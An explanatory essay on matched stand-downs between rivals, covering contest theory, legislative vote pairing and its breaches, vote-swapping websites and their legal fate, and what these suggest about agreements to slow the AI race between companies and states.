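# Matched stand-downs between rivals: pairing, vote swaps, conditional pledges and the AI race

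## Why would rivals agree to cancel their efforts against each other?

Two legislators who plan to vote on opposite sides of a bill can agree to both stay away. Their votes would have cancelled, so the margin is the same and each has time for something else. Legislators call this agreement a pair. Candidates have made deals on the same principle to keep outside groups' money out of a campaign, and voters in different places have made a related bargain by swapping votes. The idea now also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states spend heavily to stay ahead of one another.

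In a matched stand-down, each rival gives up some effort on condition that the other gives up an offsetting amount. The exchange rate is how much one side must give up for each unit the other gives up, and for two ordinary votes it is one to one. The baseline is what each side would have done without the deal. If a legislator was going to miss the vote anyway, she gives up nothing by promising to be absent, while her partner gives up a vote and gets nothing in return. Defection means carrying on with the effort one has agreed to give up, such as by voting after promising to be absent.

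Casting a vote takes little effort, so rivals save little by agreeing not to vote. They save more when competing takes a lot of effort. Economists study such cases as contests, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort compared with its rivals', and no side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, counts election advertising, lawsuits, lobbying and war among them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, adds strikes and sibling rivalry.

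### A prize worth 100

To say anything exact about a contest one needs a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. The usual choice comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who devised it to study rent-seeking, the spending of money to capture a privilege such as a monopoly:

chance of winning = own effort ÷ (own effort + rival's effort)

This rule is perhaps the most studied of its kind, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on games in which players divide resources between battlefields. Economists apply similar rules to subjects ranging from tournaments to armed conflict, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note.

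Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and effort is measured in money. A side that spends x against a rival's y expects to net 100x/(x + y) − x. Spending another unit is worthwhile as long as it adds more than 1 to expected winnings, so the best reply to y is x = √(100y) − y. If y is 25, the best reply is also 25. When both spend 25, neither can do better by changing its spending alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 and expects to net 25 after subtracting the 25 it spent. Together they spend half the value of the prize, though a coin toss would have given them the same odds.

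Now let both halve their spending.

| What the two sides spend | First side's chance | First side nets | Second side nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 (no deal) | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 12.5 and 12.5 (both halve) | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 22.9 and 12.5 (first side cheats, best reply) | 65% | 41.8 | 22.9 |
| 25 and 12.5 (first side carries on as before) | 67% | 41.7 | 20.8 |
| 6.25 and 6.25 (both cut by three-quarters) | 50% | 43.8 | 43.8 |
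| 18.75 and 6.25 (first side cheats, best reply) | 75% | 56.3 | 18.8 |

The attraction is plain. The odds have not moved, and each side keeps the 12.5 it would have spent. But each side can also do better by cheating. If the other side keeps its word, the best reply is to spend about 22.9, which nets 41.8 instead of 37.5. The cheat does not even need to work this out, since going on as if there were no deal nets almost as much. And a side that expects to be cheated has no reason to hold back either: against a rival who spends 25, it nets 20.8 by keeping the deal and 25 by abandoning it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. (The sums change if the same rivals meet again and again, or if an outsider, a competitor who has not joined the deal, can profit from the restraint of both.)

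A deal with deeper cuts is worth more but is harder to keep. When both sides agree to cut by half, a side that cheats gains 4.3. When they agree to cut by three-quarters, it gains 12.5, and the side that kept its word falls further below what it would have had without a deal. If both agree to spend nothing, a side that then spends even the smallest amount wins the whole prize. Hirshleifer thought this a serious flaw in Tullock's formula, because it means that peace can never be an equilibrium, and rivals do sometimes leave each other in peace.

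Not every rival will want the contest to end. Corchón considers two contenders who value a prize differently and finds that one who values it more than about 2.4 times as much as the other would rather compete than toss a coin for it. If the prize is worth 300 to one side and 100 to the other, the keener side spends 56.25 in equilibrium and the other spends 18.75. The keener side wins three times in four and nets 168.75 on average, compared with 150 from a coin toss. It could accept a deal that reduces spending but preserves its advantage. If both sides halve their spending, the keener side still wins three times in four and its average net gain rises to 196.9, while the other side's rises from 6.25 to 15.6.

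### Equal amounts or equal proportions

Under Tullock's formula, cuts cancel out when both sides give up the same proportion of their spending. In the last example, that meant giving up very different sums. If each side had instead given up 9.4, half of what the weaker side spends, the ratio between them would have gone from three to one to five to one. The weaker side's chance of winning would have dropped from 25% to 17%, and nearly all the benefit of the deal would have gone to its opponent.

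In an ordinary vote, by contrast, only the difference between the two sides counts, so equal numbers of absences cancel out. A motion that leads by 60 to 40 still leads by 20 after ten members on each side go home. If half of each side went home instead, the lead would shrink to ten.

The exchange rate can vary even within one chamber. Treaties, constitutional amendments and bills that the president has vetoed need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so the practice is to pair two members in favour with one against, according to the manual of Senate procedure published by the GPO (1992), the federal government's printer. Suppose 66 senators favour a treaty and 34 oppose it, so it narrowly fails. If two senators on each side pair one for one, the vote becomes 64 to 32, which is exactly two-thirds, and the treaty passes. If two supporters pair with one opponent instead, the vote is 64 to 33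 and the treaty fails, as it would have without pairing.

Hirshleifer proposed a difference rule for contests in general:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (rival's effort − own effort)))

Here k sets how much a gap in effort matters. With k at 0.04, a side that is 10 ahead wins about 60% of the time, whether the efforts are 10 and 0 or 110 and 100. Under Tullock's formula, a side with 10 against 0 is certain to win, while a side with 110 against 100 has only a 52% chance. Hirshleifer thought his rule fit better when a side that does not resist still keeps something, because the victor gets tired or cannot find all the spoils.

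The choice of rule also affects how tempting it is to cheat. In Hirshleifer's own example, with k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, the first unit of effort against an idle rival adds exactly 1 to expected winnings, which is what it costs, and every later unit adds less. Neither side gains by starting, so each nets 50 and they hardly need a deal. If the prize were any larger, each side would gain by making some effort while the other stayed idle.

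Corchón objects that under difference rules the odds depend on the units, because counting the same spending in cents instead of dollars makes the gap a hundred times as wide. This is a fair objection for money, but a weaker one where effort has a natural unit, such as a vote or perhaps a month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the difference rule to AI companies, replacing spending with the date each company reaches a given level of capability. If every company arrives a month later, nobody's odds change. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a company with a year's lead over a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the market. If this model is right, two developers have to match months of delay, and equal cuts in computing power will work only if they delay both by the same amount of time.

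### Ord's moral trade

In the examples so far, both rivals wanted the same prize and saved their own money. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Ord (2015) looks at people who oppose each other on principle. He uses the term for any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his cases, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity to support it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Both think well of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam and would rather it get the $2,000, so they give the money to Oxfam, though neither has changed their mind about guns.

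The trade can work even if the two gifts are not equally effective and the pair disagree about how effective they are. Suppose each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees $1,000 to both campaigns as a net $500 for their own, whereas the trade sends $2,000 to Oxfam. Each should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter of the good of a dollar to their cause. Ord also imagines a market in which donors name an exchange rate, for instance by offering to cancel each dollar of their own against 80 cents pledged to the other side.

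In one variation, Ord writes that if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could cancel $1,000 each and Christopher would still give the other $9,000. This keeps the balance only if the outcome depends on the difference in spending. If Tullock's formula held and these two were the only donors, the swap would cut Rebecca's chance of winning from one in eleven to zero. Real donors give only a small part of a large campaign's money, so for them the exchange rate that keeps the odds the same under the formula is roughly the ratio of the campaigns' totals. If one side outspends the other three to one, three of its dollars cancel one of the other side's.

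Ord sees lack of trust as the main practical obstacle, and he distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is about whether the other party did what they promised. Receipts help with that, and so does money in escrow that a cheat would forfeit. Counterfactual trust is about whether the other party would have acted the same way without the deal. Rebecca, for example, may never have meant to give the $1,000. Ord thinks contract law is probably powerless here, and that longer deals make the problem worse because people can hardly say what they themselves would have been doing years from now. He expects the problem to be smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character, but most rivals don't fit that description.

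Lying about a baseline can gain a side as much as breaking the agreement outright. Suppose the prize is again 100, and a side that would have spent 25 claims it had planned to spend 50. It halves this to 25, while its rival honestly halves its own spending to 12.5. The first side nets 41.7, the same as if it had given its true baseline and then not cut at all, yet it has technically kept its word. Ord raises a related worry that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful on balance, since people would stop making offers that backfired, but he grants that it could cancel a good part of the gains.

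Ord also cautions that the outcome of a successful trade is better by the standards of the two people who made it, but people outside the trade may find it worse.

### Where an AI race differs from a vote

The two absent legislators lose nothing, because their votes would only have cancelled each other, but an AI company's research also produces things people use. Corchón argues that a policymaker acting for the public good would stop many contests over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a contest in research and development. Productive effort reduces the gain from standing down. If each unit of spending also earns its owner half a unit from useful products, giving it up saves only the other half. If it earns back a whole unit or more, the rivals gain nothing from matched cuts, even if the competitive effects of their spending cancel exactly.

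*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a firm that stops developing keeps earning from what it has already built. Further development also raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While that risk is small compared with what further progress would earn, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. The firms are then no longer in the prisoner's dilemma of the table above, because a firm that can see its rival has stopped doesn't want to cheat, so each needs assurance that the other has stopped.

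Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) for two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. They assume that losing control of such a system would harm both the developer and its rival. If the states think that harm would be great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest.

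How much this helps depends on who bears the harm. In the contest for the prize of 100, suppose each unit of effort also causes an expected accident loss of 1. If the loss falls wholly on the side making the effort, that side loses 2 per unit, 1 in effort and 1 in expected harm, and the rivals settle at 12.5 each without a deal. If they share the loss equally, each counts only its own half and they settle at 16.7 each. If it falls on people outside the contest, the rivals stay at 25 each.

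In Gan's model of three AI companies, the loss is of the shared kind. A company accepts another month's delay only if the month removes enough danger to make up for what the company gives up by waiting. When one rule binds all three, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.0025. For a company racing on its own, the figure is 0.083. A small part of the gap arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the rest comes from competition for the market. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but they imply that a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again. The common pace is also the best one only for the three companies, because Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

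## How does pairing work in legislatures, and when is it broken?

Members of the US Congress have paired since at least 1824, according to the R Street Institute's *Pairing In An Emergency*. In 1840 a congressman explained that he had not voted because he had paired off with a colleague who needed to go home. John Quincy Adams, the former president and by then a House member, denounced the practice as unconstitutional. The House kept the practice and wrote pairs into its rules in 1880, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

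Pairing lets the absent member tell voters that her absence did not affect the result. Her partner may benefit too. R Street points out that a member who would rather not take a position on an awkward question can stay out of the vote and call it a favour to a colleague.

### Live, specific and general pairs

In a live pair, one member is away and the other is in the chamber. In the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pairing in Congressional Voting* (2015), the member who is present votes, then withdraws the vote, announces that she has a pair, names the absent colleague and says which side each of them is on. The clerk leaves her vote out of the total, and the Congressional Record prints the pair after the result.

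In a specific pair, both members are away. They state their positions beforehand, and the Record lists their names after the vote. The Record also lists general pairs, but without either member's position.

When the House rewrote its rules in January 1999, it dropped specific and general pairs and kept only live ones. A member who misses a vote can still tell his constituents how he would have voted by putting a statement in the Congressional Record, but no opponent gives up a vote in exchange.

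In a live pair, the member who is present gives up the vote she was about to cast. Suppose a bill would pass by 215 to 214 if everybody turned up, but one supporter is ill. The vote would then be tied at 214, and the bill would fail because the House's current manual treats a tied question as lost. An opponent who agrees to a live pair with the sick member lets the bill pass by 214 to 213.

On most votes, a member who withholds her vote as part of a live pair doesn't change the result. If a bill would have passed by 230 to 199 at full attendance, one vote more or less makes no difference. As long as everyone else votes and a simple majority decides, a single live pair can change the result only if the full chamber would have tied or split by one vote.

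Members in specific and general pairs may give up nothing, since both might have missed the vote anyway. Like Ord's charity donors, each has to take the other's word about what they would have done without the pair.

### Who arranges a pair, and who can see it

The Senate's Standing Rules do not mention pairing. Senators arrange pairs among themselves, and in a live pair the senator who is present announces it. If both are away, the floor leader or the senator managing the bill announces the pair for them, as Judd Gregg did in 2007 for Ted Stevens and Daniel Inouye. The Congressional Record lists paired senators as not voting.

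In both chambers of Congress, a live pair is public, including the members' names and positions. Neither chamber has a rule against pairing on important votes, but both pair two members with one on votes that need a two-thirds majority. A majority must be present for either chamber to do business, which limits how many members can stay away.

In the British House of Commons, MPs arrange pairs through the whips, the party officials who manage attendance and voting. Both members normally stay out of the vote. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Pairing*, the House does not recognise the arrangement, but MPs must register it with the whips and cannot use it in votes "of great political importance". The whips generally don't publish the list of pairs.

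This secrecy can harm the members themselves. Milton, in *The Antiquity of Anonymous Pairing*, complains that the official record does not distinguish an MP who is paired from one who is abstaining in protest or one who hasn't turned up. Voters who look up their MP's record online may conclude that a member in hospital was idle. Milton wants the House to publish pairs without giving the reasons for them.

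Australian whips also arrange pairs, which they record in a pair book. The Speaker has no official knowledge of any pair. *Pairing up* (Rhodes 2016), an explainer for the Museum of Australian Democracy, traces this position to 1925, when Speaker William Watt declared that pairing was a matter for members and nothing to do with him. Staff lock the chamber doors once a vote begins, but they still let paired members leave.

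Australian parties have sometimes used standing pairs, with the prime minister automatically paired with the leader of the opposition except on votes that either particularly wanted to attend. Whips can also change the terms whenever they like, as the opposition did in 2010, when the government had no majority in the lower house, and in 2016, when it had one seat more than it needed.

### Two pairs that held

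On 27 June 2003 the US House voted on a bill to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Ernest Istook of Oklahoma voted no. Before the chair announced the result, Istook said he had a pair with Bill Young of Florida, who was at a funeral, and changed his vote to "present". The bill passed by 216 to 215. If Istook had let his vote stand, and nobody else had changed theirs, the bill would have failed on a tie.

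The better-known case is the Senate's vote to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in October 2018. Steve Daines of Montana supported Kavanaugh but was at his daughter's wedding. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska opposed him and announced she would vote "present" to offset Daines's absence. The Senate confirmed Kavanaugh 50 to 48. Murkowski could have voted no without changing the outcome, but Daines would then have had to decide whether a one-vote margin was safe enough for him to stay at the wedding.

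All four of these members were Republicans. Istook and Murkowski were dissenters, and by pairing they helped their own party's leaders, who wanted the bill passed and the judge confirmed. Although the members of each pair disagreed about the question, these are weak tests of whether rivals can trust each other, because neither bargain was between opposing parties.

### Broken pairs

In May 1976 the Labour government won a Commons vote on its bill to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries by 304 to 303. The Conservatives said a Labour member had voted despite being paired. Without that vote, the result would have been a tie. In response, the Conservatives, then led by Margaret Thatcher, broke off all pairing, so Labour had to get ministers and sick backbenchers to Westminster for votes they could otherwise have missed.

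The July 2018 breach is better documented. Brandon Lewis, the Conservative Party's chairman, had a pair with Jo Swinson, a Liberal Democrat who was at home with a new baby. Lewis voted with the government in two divisions on trade legislation. The government won one by 307 to 301 and lost the other by 305 to 301, so his vote changed neither result. He called it a mistake, and he and his whips apologised. The House doesn't recognise pairing agreements, so it had little basis for penalising him, and he suffered no formal penalty.

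The excuse is hard to believe fully. Milton notes that Lewis abstained, as agreed, in the day's other votes, which were less close. A member who had forgotten his pair would probably have forgotten it in those votes too. Honest lapses do happen, though. Rhodes describes an Australian member who forgot he was paired and turned up to vote.

On Good Friday 2018, Bernie Finn and Craig Ondarchie, two Liberals in the upper house of the Australian state of Victoria, broke their pairs to help defeat a Labor bill to reorganise the fire services. The house had sat through the night, and they had asked for pairs on religious grounds because the sitting was running into the holiday. Labor agreed to keep two of its own members out. Finn and Ondarchie then came back into the chamber and voted, and the bill fell by 19 to 18. Their side defended the tactic as a way to stop a bad bill. The result stood, and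 Labor passed its reform only in 2019, after an election.

A whip can also cheat without any member breaking a promise. In 1996 opposition parties accused Conservative government whips of pairing the same three Conservatives with six opposition MPs. Each opposition MP would have believed that his absence was matched by a different Conservative's, but the government would have lost only three votes to the opposition's six, a net gain of three. Lewis's breach came to light quickly because the Commons publishes how each MP votes. An opposition MP in 1996 could see that his own partner had stayed away, but he would not know that someone else had the same partner unless the opposition parties compared their lists.

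### Why most members keep their word

Even so, Milton calls broken pairs "exceedingly rare" in the Commons, though this is hard to check because pairs that go smoothly leave no public trace. The law does not enforce pairs. Rhodes writes that nothing stops a paired Australian MP from voting, although colleagues and the press would probably think less of him.

Whips have a stronger reason than individual MPs to make sure their members honour pairs. An MP who breaks a pair gains one vote on one occasion, but the whips on both sides have to deal with each other again the following week. If the injured side refuses further pairs, the MP's whole party suffers, because his colleagues can no longer travel on ministerial business or go to a hospital appointment without putting votes at risk. Whips also keep the lists of pairs, which would show who had broken one.

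The threat of ending pairing works less well when one side needs pairs more than the other. A government with a tiny majority might lose an important vote, or even fall, because one of its members is ill. The opposition expects to lose most votes, and government absences give it a chance to win, so it may be happy to see pairing end. In 2016 Australia's Labor opposition refused pairs to government MPs to test their thin majority, according to Milton.

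### Does pairing fail on decisive votes?

The vote counts in the cases above allow a rough test of the common view that pairs hold on routine votes and fail on decisive ones. The last column shows what the count would have been if the paired members had done the opposite and everyone else had voted as they did.

| Vote | What became of the pair | Actual count | Count if they had done the opposite |
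|---|---|---|---|
| US House, Medicare drugs, 2003 | Held | Passed, 216–215 | Failed, 216–216 |
| US Senate, Kavanaugh, 2018 | Held | Confirmed, 50–48 | Confirmed, 50–49 |
| UK Commons, nationalisation, 1976 | Allegedly broken | Government won, 304–303 | Tied, 303–303 |
| UK Commons, trade, first vote, 2018 | Broken | Government won, 307–301 | Government won, 306–301 |
| UK Commons, trade, second vote, 2018 | Broken | Government lost, 305–301 | Government lost, 305–300 |
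| Victoria, fire services, 2018 | Two pairs broken | Bill failed, 19–18 | Bill passed, 18–17 |

The closeness of the vote does not separate the pairs that held from those that were broken. The Medicare pair held even though the vote was as close as a vote can be and the outcome depended on the pair. Lewis twice broke his pair in votes he could not have swung, although he would not have known the exact count when he voted.

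Party advantage better separates the pairs that were kept from those that were broken. Istook and Murkowski helped their own leaders by keeping their word, whereas Lewis and the two Victorians helped theirs by breaking it. These are only a few famous cases, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often pairs fail. But the pattern fits the whips' incentives. A party has little reason to risk its future pairs over a vote whose result is already settled, and much more reason when one extra vote might decide something it badly wants.

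The table also leaves out refusals to pair, which are the most common way pairing fails on a decisive vote. In June 2018 Naz Shah, a Labour MP with severe nerve damage, temporarily left hospital and came to the Commons in a wheelchair to vote on Brexit because Conservative whips had turned down her request for a pair.

The most famous refusal to pair came before the vote of no confidence that brought down James Callaghan's Labour government in March 1979. Alfred Broughton, a Labour MP, was dying, and Labour's deputy chief whip, Walter Harrison, could not find a Conservative who would stay away to match his absence. As the story goes, Harrison's Conservative counterpart, Bernard Weatherill, then offered to stay away himself, but Harrison declined because it would have ended Weatherill's career. Callaghan would not let Broughton travel to the vote, the government lost by one vote, and Broughton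 died a few days later.

Harrison declined the offer, so this isn't an example of a pair that held, though it is rightly told as a story about honour between opponents. If he had accepted, the vote would have been tied, and by convention the Speaker breaks a tie on a question of confidence in the government's favour. Weatherill would have saved a government that his whole party was trying to remove. His offer suggests that personal trust between whips can survive even a vote like that one, though judging by Harrison's answer, both men knew what Weatherill's party would do to him.

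Excluding major votes from pairing may help to protect it on routine ones. If MPs know in advance that pairs don't apply to a confidence vote, nobody has to choose between keeping a promise and saving a government, and the whips can resume arranging pairs the next day. But the excluded votes are the ones where an absent member most wants her vote to count.

### The US House tries again

That difficulty came up in the U.S. House in 2025. The House had allowed proxy voting, in which an absent member names a colleague to cast her vote, from 2020 until Republicans ended it in 2023. Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, proposed bringing it back for new parents for up to 12 weeks after a birth. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, joined her and collected the 218 signatures needed to force a vote over Speaker Mike Johnson's objections.

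Johnson first tried to block them with a clause in a procedural measure on other bills. On 1 April nine Republicans voted with the Democrats to defeat the measure by 222 to 206, and he sent the House home for the week. That weekend he and Luna agreed to drop proxy voting and revive pairing instead. The House approved the new arrangement on 8 April. Wolfensberger, writing in *The Hill*, puts the vote at 213 to 211, with nine members not voting.

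The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 293* (2025) has the clerk read out pairs from a signed written list before the chair announces a result, and it has the Congressional Record print the list. Its wording is almost the same as that of the 1880 rule, and it applies only to the Congress that ends in January 2027. Any member can use it, not only new parents. The House had never abolished live pairs, so the resolution mainly restored the written list, and with it a way to record pairs between members who were both away. *Johnson, Luna struck a deal to end their feud over remote voting* (Ferris, Fox and Stracqualursi) explains that these "dead" pairs do not affect the outcome, because neither member was going to vote.

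A new parent who wanted to affect the outcome still needed a live pair, and on a party-line vote that meant finding an opponent willing to give up a vote. Pettersen gave the example of that week's Republican budget plan, on which a Republican would have had to vote "present" to offset her absence. Republicans who needed a partner had the same problem, because Pete Aguilar, chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said his members would not take part. Luna conceded that pairing wasn't what she had wanted but called it a step in the right direction, as Roll Call's *House rejects proxy voting for new parents, chooses ‘pairing’ instead* (2025) reported.

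The scheme could still work for members of the same party who disagree with each other, as Istook and Young did. News From The States made this point at the time. But members of the same party rarely disagree on the party-line votes for which Pettersen and Luna wanted a remedy.

There seems to be no published count of pairs between House members since then, but indirect evidence suggests that pairing has not solved the problem. In September 2026 Pettersen returned to the Rules Committee to ask for proxy voting, according to Roll Call's *Members renew proxy voting push ahead of next Congress* (2026). She told the committee that her son had taken 24 flights by the age of six months. In November, CBS News' *Too many House Republicans aren't showing up for work* reported that Republican absences were holding up legislation shortly before the party was due to lose control of Congress. Democrats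 who wanted those bills delayed had no reason to offer pairs.

A proxy vote avoids this obstacle because the absent member needs only a colleague she trusts, not an opponent's consent. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, said in September that he would add proxy voting for new parents to the House rules if his party won the majority. The Commons had already begun a trial of proxy votes for new parents in January 2019, six months after Lewis broke his pair with Swinson.

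Proxy voting can also be abused. During the pandemic, members of both parties used it to attend fundraisers or go on holiday without losing their votes. Pettersen and her allies would therefore limit it to absences with easily checked reasons, such as pregnancy and childbirth, which Pettersen said "you can't fake."

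## How do vote-swapping sites work, and are they legal?

Ordinary voters also bargain over their votes, but they have no whips to find them partners and no public record of how they voted. Since 2000, a series of websites has solved the first problem by introducing strangers to each other. The second is harder to solve because the secret ballot is meant to prevent voters from proving how they voted.

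### One swap on voteswap2000.com

Before the American presidential election of 2000, polls showed George W. Bush, the Republican, and Al Gore, the Democrat, almost level. Ralph Nader of the Green Party had no chance of winning, but with 5% of the national vote his party would qualify for federal money at later elections. The Electoral College chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. In a swing state, which either main candidate might win, Nader's supporters risked handing victory to Bush. They didn't run that risk in a safe state, where the winner was not in doubt and Gore's supporters gained nothing by voting for him.

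Jamie Raskin, then a law professor and now a Democratic congressman, proposed in the online magazine *Slate* that these two groups trade votes. On 26 October, twelve days before the election, William Cody opened voteswap2000.com to help them do so. The appeals judge Raymond Fisher described the site in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), the ruling that ended the lawsuit over it.

Suppose a Nader supporter in Florida and a Gore supporter in Massachusetts visited the site. Each entered their state and preferred candidate. The site, which classified states by recent polls, gave the two each other's email addresses. They wrote to each other, and if each trusted the other, the Floridian promised to vote for Gore and the Massachusetts voter promised to vote for Nader. If both kept their word, Nader's national total stayed the same and Gore gained a vote where he needed one. The site reminded users that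 this was "just a friendly agreement".

The site matched 5,041 people in the four days before it closed. Each swap takes two people, so there were at most about 2,500 swaps, though some later accounts give the number as 5,041. Nobody knows how many of the people voted as agreed.

To show what swaps could do on a larger scale, Fisher imagines a swing state where 49% of voters support Bush, 48% support Gore and 3% support Nader, and all of Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. Bush wins without swaps, but if every Nader supporter swaps with somebody in a safe state, Gore wins by 51 to 49.

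### Allies and opponents

The Floridian and her partner are near-allies. Both want Gore to beat Bush, and neither gives up any effort against the other. They gain at Bush's expense because a vote for Gore matters more in Florida than in Massachusetts, while a vote for Nader counts the same towards his 5% target in any state.

Voters on opposing sides can make a different kind of bargain, which Sam Husseini has promoted as VotePact. In *VotePact*, an interview published by the voting-reform group FairVote, he agreed that a husband and wife could use it. In 2016, one might have planned to vote for Hillary Clinton and the other for Donald Trump, each mainly to stop the other's candidate. Under the pact, both vote for third-party candidates they actually like, and the margin between Clinton and Trump doesn't change. As Bustle pointed out, the two voters should come from the same state, since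 a vote withheld from Clinton in California does not offset one withheld from Trump in Ohio.

In August 2016, a super PAC supporting Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate, automated this idea in a project called Balanced Rebellion. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they act independently of the candidate. The site asked people who liked Johnson which main candidate they would otherwise feel obliged to vote for, then paired people who gave opposing answers. *Dead Abe Lincoln Says* (Doherty, 2016) reports that users learned only their partner's first name. By 7 September, 33,393 people had signed up from the Democratic side and 33,036 from the Republican side, and the site had made 30,819 matches, according to *Pro-Gary Johnson "Balanced Rebellion" Ad Viral Sensation of this Political Cycle* (Doherty, 2016).

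In *The Balanced Rebellion*, Husseini says the super PAC rebranded his idea, and credits it with helping Johnson to the best third-party result since Ross Perot's in the 1990s. The matching can't have contributed much, because Johnson received about 4.5 million votes and the 61,638 people matched by early September would be 1.4% of them even if everyone kept the bargain. The project's comic video, which had more than 17 million views by then, may have won him more votes than the pacts did.

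A matched stand-down between competing companies would resemble VotePact, because each side would give up something it was going to use against the other. It would also carry the same risk from cheating. If a Clinton voter keeps a pact and her partner secretly votes for Trump, she has given Trump a one-vote advantage in her own state, which is what she feared. Cheating does far less harm when the partners are near-allies. If the man in Massachusetts votes for Gore after all, the Floridian has still helped to stop Bush, and Nader's national total is one vote lower than it would have been. If she cheats, he has given up a vote that Gore didn't need.

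Two companies standing down together would fear that an outsider would gain from their restraint, which is the outcome both partners in a VotePact want.

### From California's threat to the court's ruling

On 30 October 2000 Bill Jones, the Republican secretary of state who ran California's elections, wrote to the owners of voteswap2000.com. He said they were committing a crime by brokering votes and threatened to prosecute them. He cited sections of state law that forbid anyone to give or take money or other "valuable consideration" for a vote. The owners immediately switched off the matching and emailed everyone they had matched to warn that swapping might be illegal. The owners of votexchange2000.com, a similar site, had received no letter but did the same when they heard about this one.

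Jones left alone the sites that only recommended swapping. He targeted voteswap2000.com even though it did not offer swaps to people who said they lived in California, which it considered to be leaning towards Gore but not safe enough. The secretaries of state of Oregon and Minnesota agreed with Jones that swapping was illegal, while those of Maine, Michigan and Nebraska thought it was legal.

The two sites' founders sued on 2 November, along with two people who had wanted to use the sites. The trial court refused to let the sites reopen before the election. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. More than 97,000 people in the state voted for Nader.

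The lawsuit went on for years. The trial court dismissed the claim for damages and put the rest on hold so that state courts could interpret the state's law first. On 6 February 2003, in *Porter v. Jones*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed this and allowed the case to proceed, as JURIST's *Vote-swapping ruling* (2003) noted, but it did not yet rule on whether swapping was legal. Meanwhile, Jones's successor had written to ask the state legislature to clarify the law, and promised to leave such sites alone until it did. The trial court took this to mean the dispute was over.

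The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Porter v. Bowen* on 6 August 2007, because the successor had also left office and his letter did not bind whoever came next. The court then ruled that Jones had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. He owed no damages, because no court had considered vote swapping before and the law in 2000 was unclear. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case before a larger panel of judges, over a dissent.

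### Is a promise a kind of payment?

Fisher first reasoned that the swappers' emails discussed candidates, which is the sort of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly, and that their agreements expressed support for a candidate and worry about the winner-take-all system. He compared the agreements with *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a candidate's promise to take a pay cut if elected. That promise might have saved voters a little tax, whereas a vote swapper gets only a slightly better chance of the election result he wants.

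California could still restrict the sites if it had a good enough reason and restricted no more than it needed to. It offered three reasons. One was preventing corruption, which Fisher took to mean illicit payments. But users traded votes only for other votes, and votexchange2000.com told them to keep money out of it. Another was that swapping subverted the Electoral College. Fisher replied that everyone still voted in their own state and the candidate with the most votes there still won it.

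Fraud was a more serious concern. A user could lie about where he lived, trade the same vote several times under different email addresses, or promise a vote he did not intend to cast. Fisher answered that there was no evidence of any of this, that the sites had warned their users, and that a cheat would have had to write to each victim separately. He added that the state had not shown why a milder measure, such as requiring users to give a voter registration number, would fail.

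The lack of evidence of cheating means little, because the matching on voteswap2000.com ran for only four days and users could not find out if their partners voted the wrong way. The point about milder measures is better, though a registration number would show only who the partner was and where he could vote.

The state also weakened its case by conceding at the hearing that two people could legally swap votes without a website. If the swap itself is legal, it is hard to see why introducing the two people should be a crime.

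The 2008 dissent compared vote swapping to vote buying, arguing that a promise given in return for a vote is a thing of value. The argument has some force, since each swapper wants the other's promise enough to give up their own vote for it. Some later sites set an exchange rate. In 2024, Swap Your Vote offered two votes in safe states for one in a swing state, according to The Intercept (2024).

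The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defended the ruling in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site*. In a later post there, he answered the dissent by pointing out that legislators routinely trade votes for votes, although they may not trade them for money, and that candidates promise policies to people who vote for them. If anything of value counted as a payment, these trades and promises would also be bribes.

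Volokh's examples show that value alone can't be the test, but they don't fully settle whether voters should be free to do what legislators do. Constituents can see how a legislator voted and remove her, whereas a voter answers to nobody. Perhaps a better reason for treating swaps differently from vote buying is that an honest swapper has only one vote to offer, while a rich man can buy thousands. Someone who swaps under ten email addresses escapes that limit, which is why the fraud argument was California's strongest.

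### How far the ruling reaches

The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in nine western states, including California and Oregon, but not in Minnesota. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on vote swapping. Fisher limited his conclusion to swaps "conducted honestly and without money changing hands", and he left open whether a state could make the sites check their users' identities. His reasoning would probably also protect VotePact, whose users trade only votes. It would not help two companies that agreed to hold back, because their problem would be competition law.

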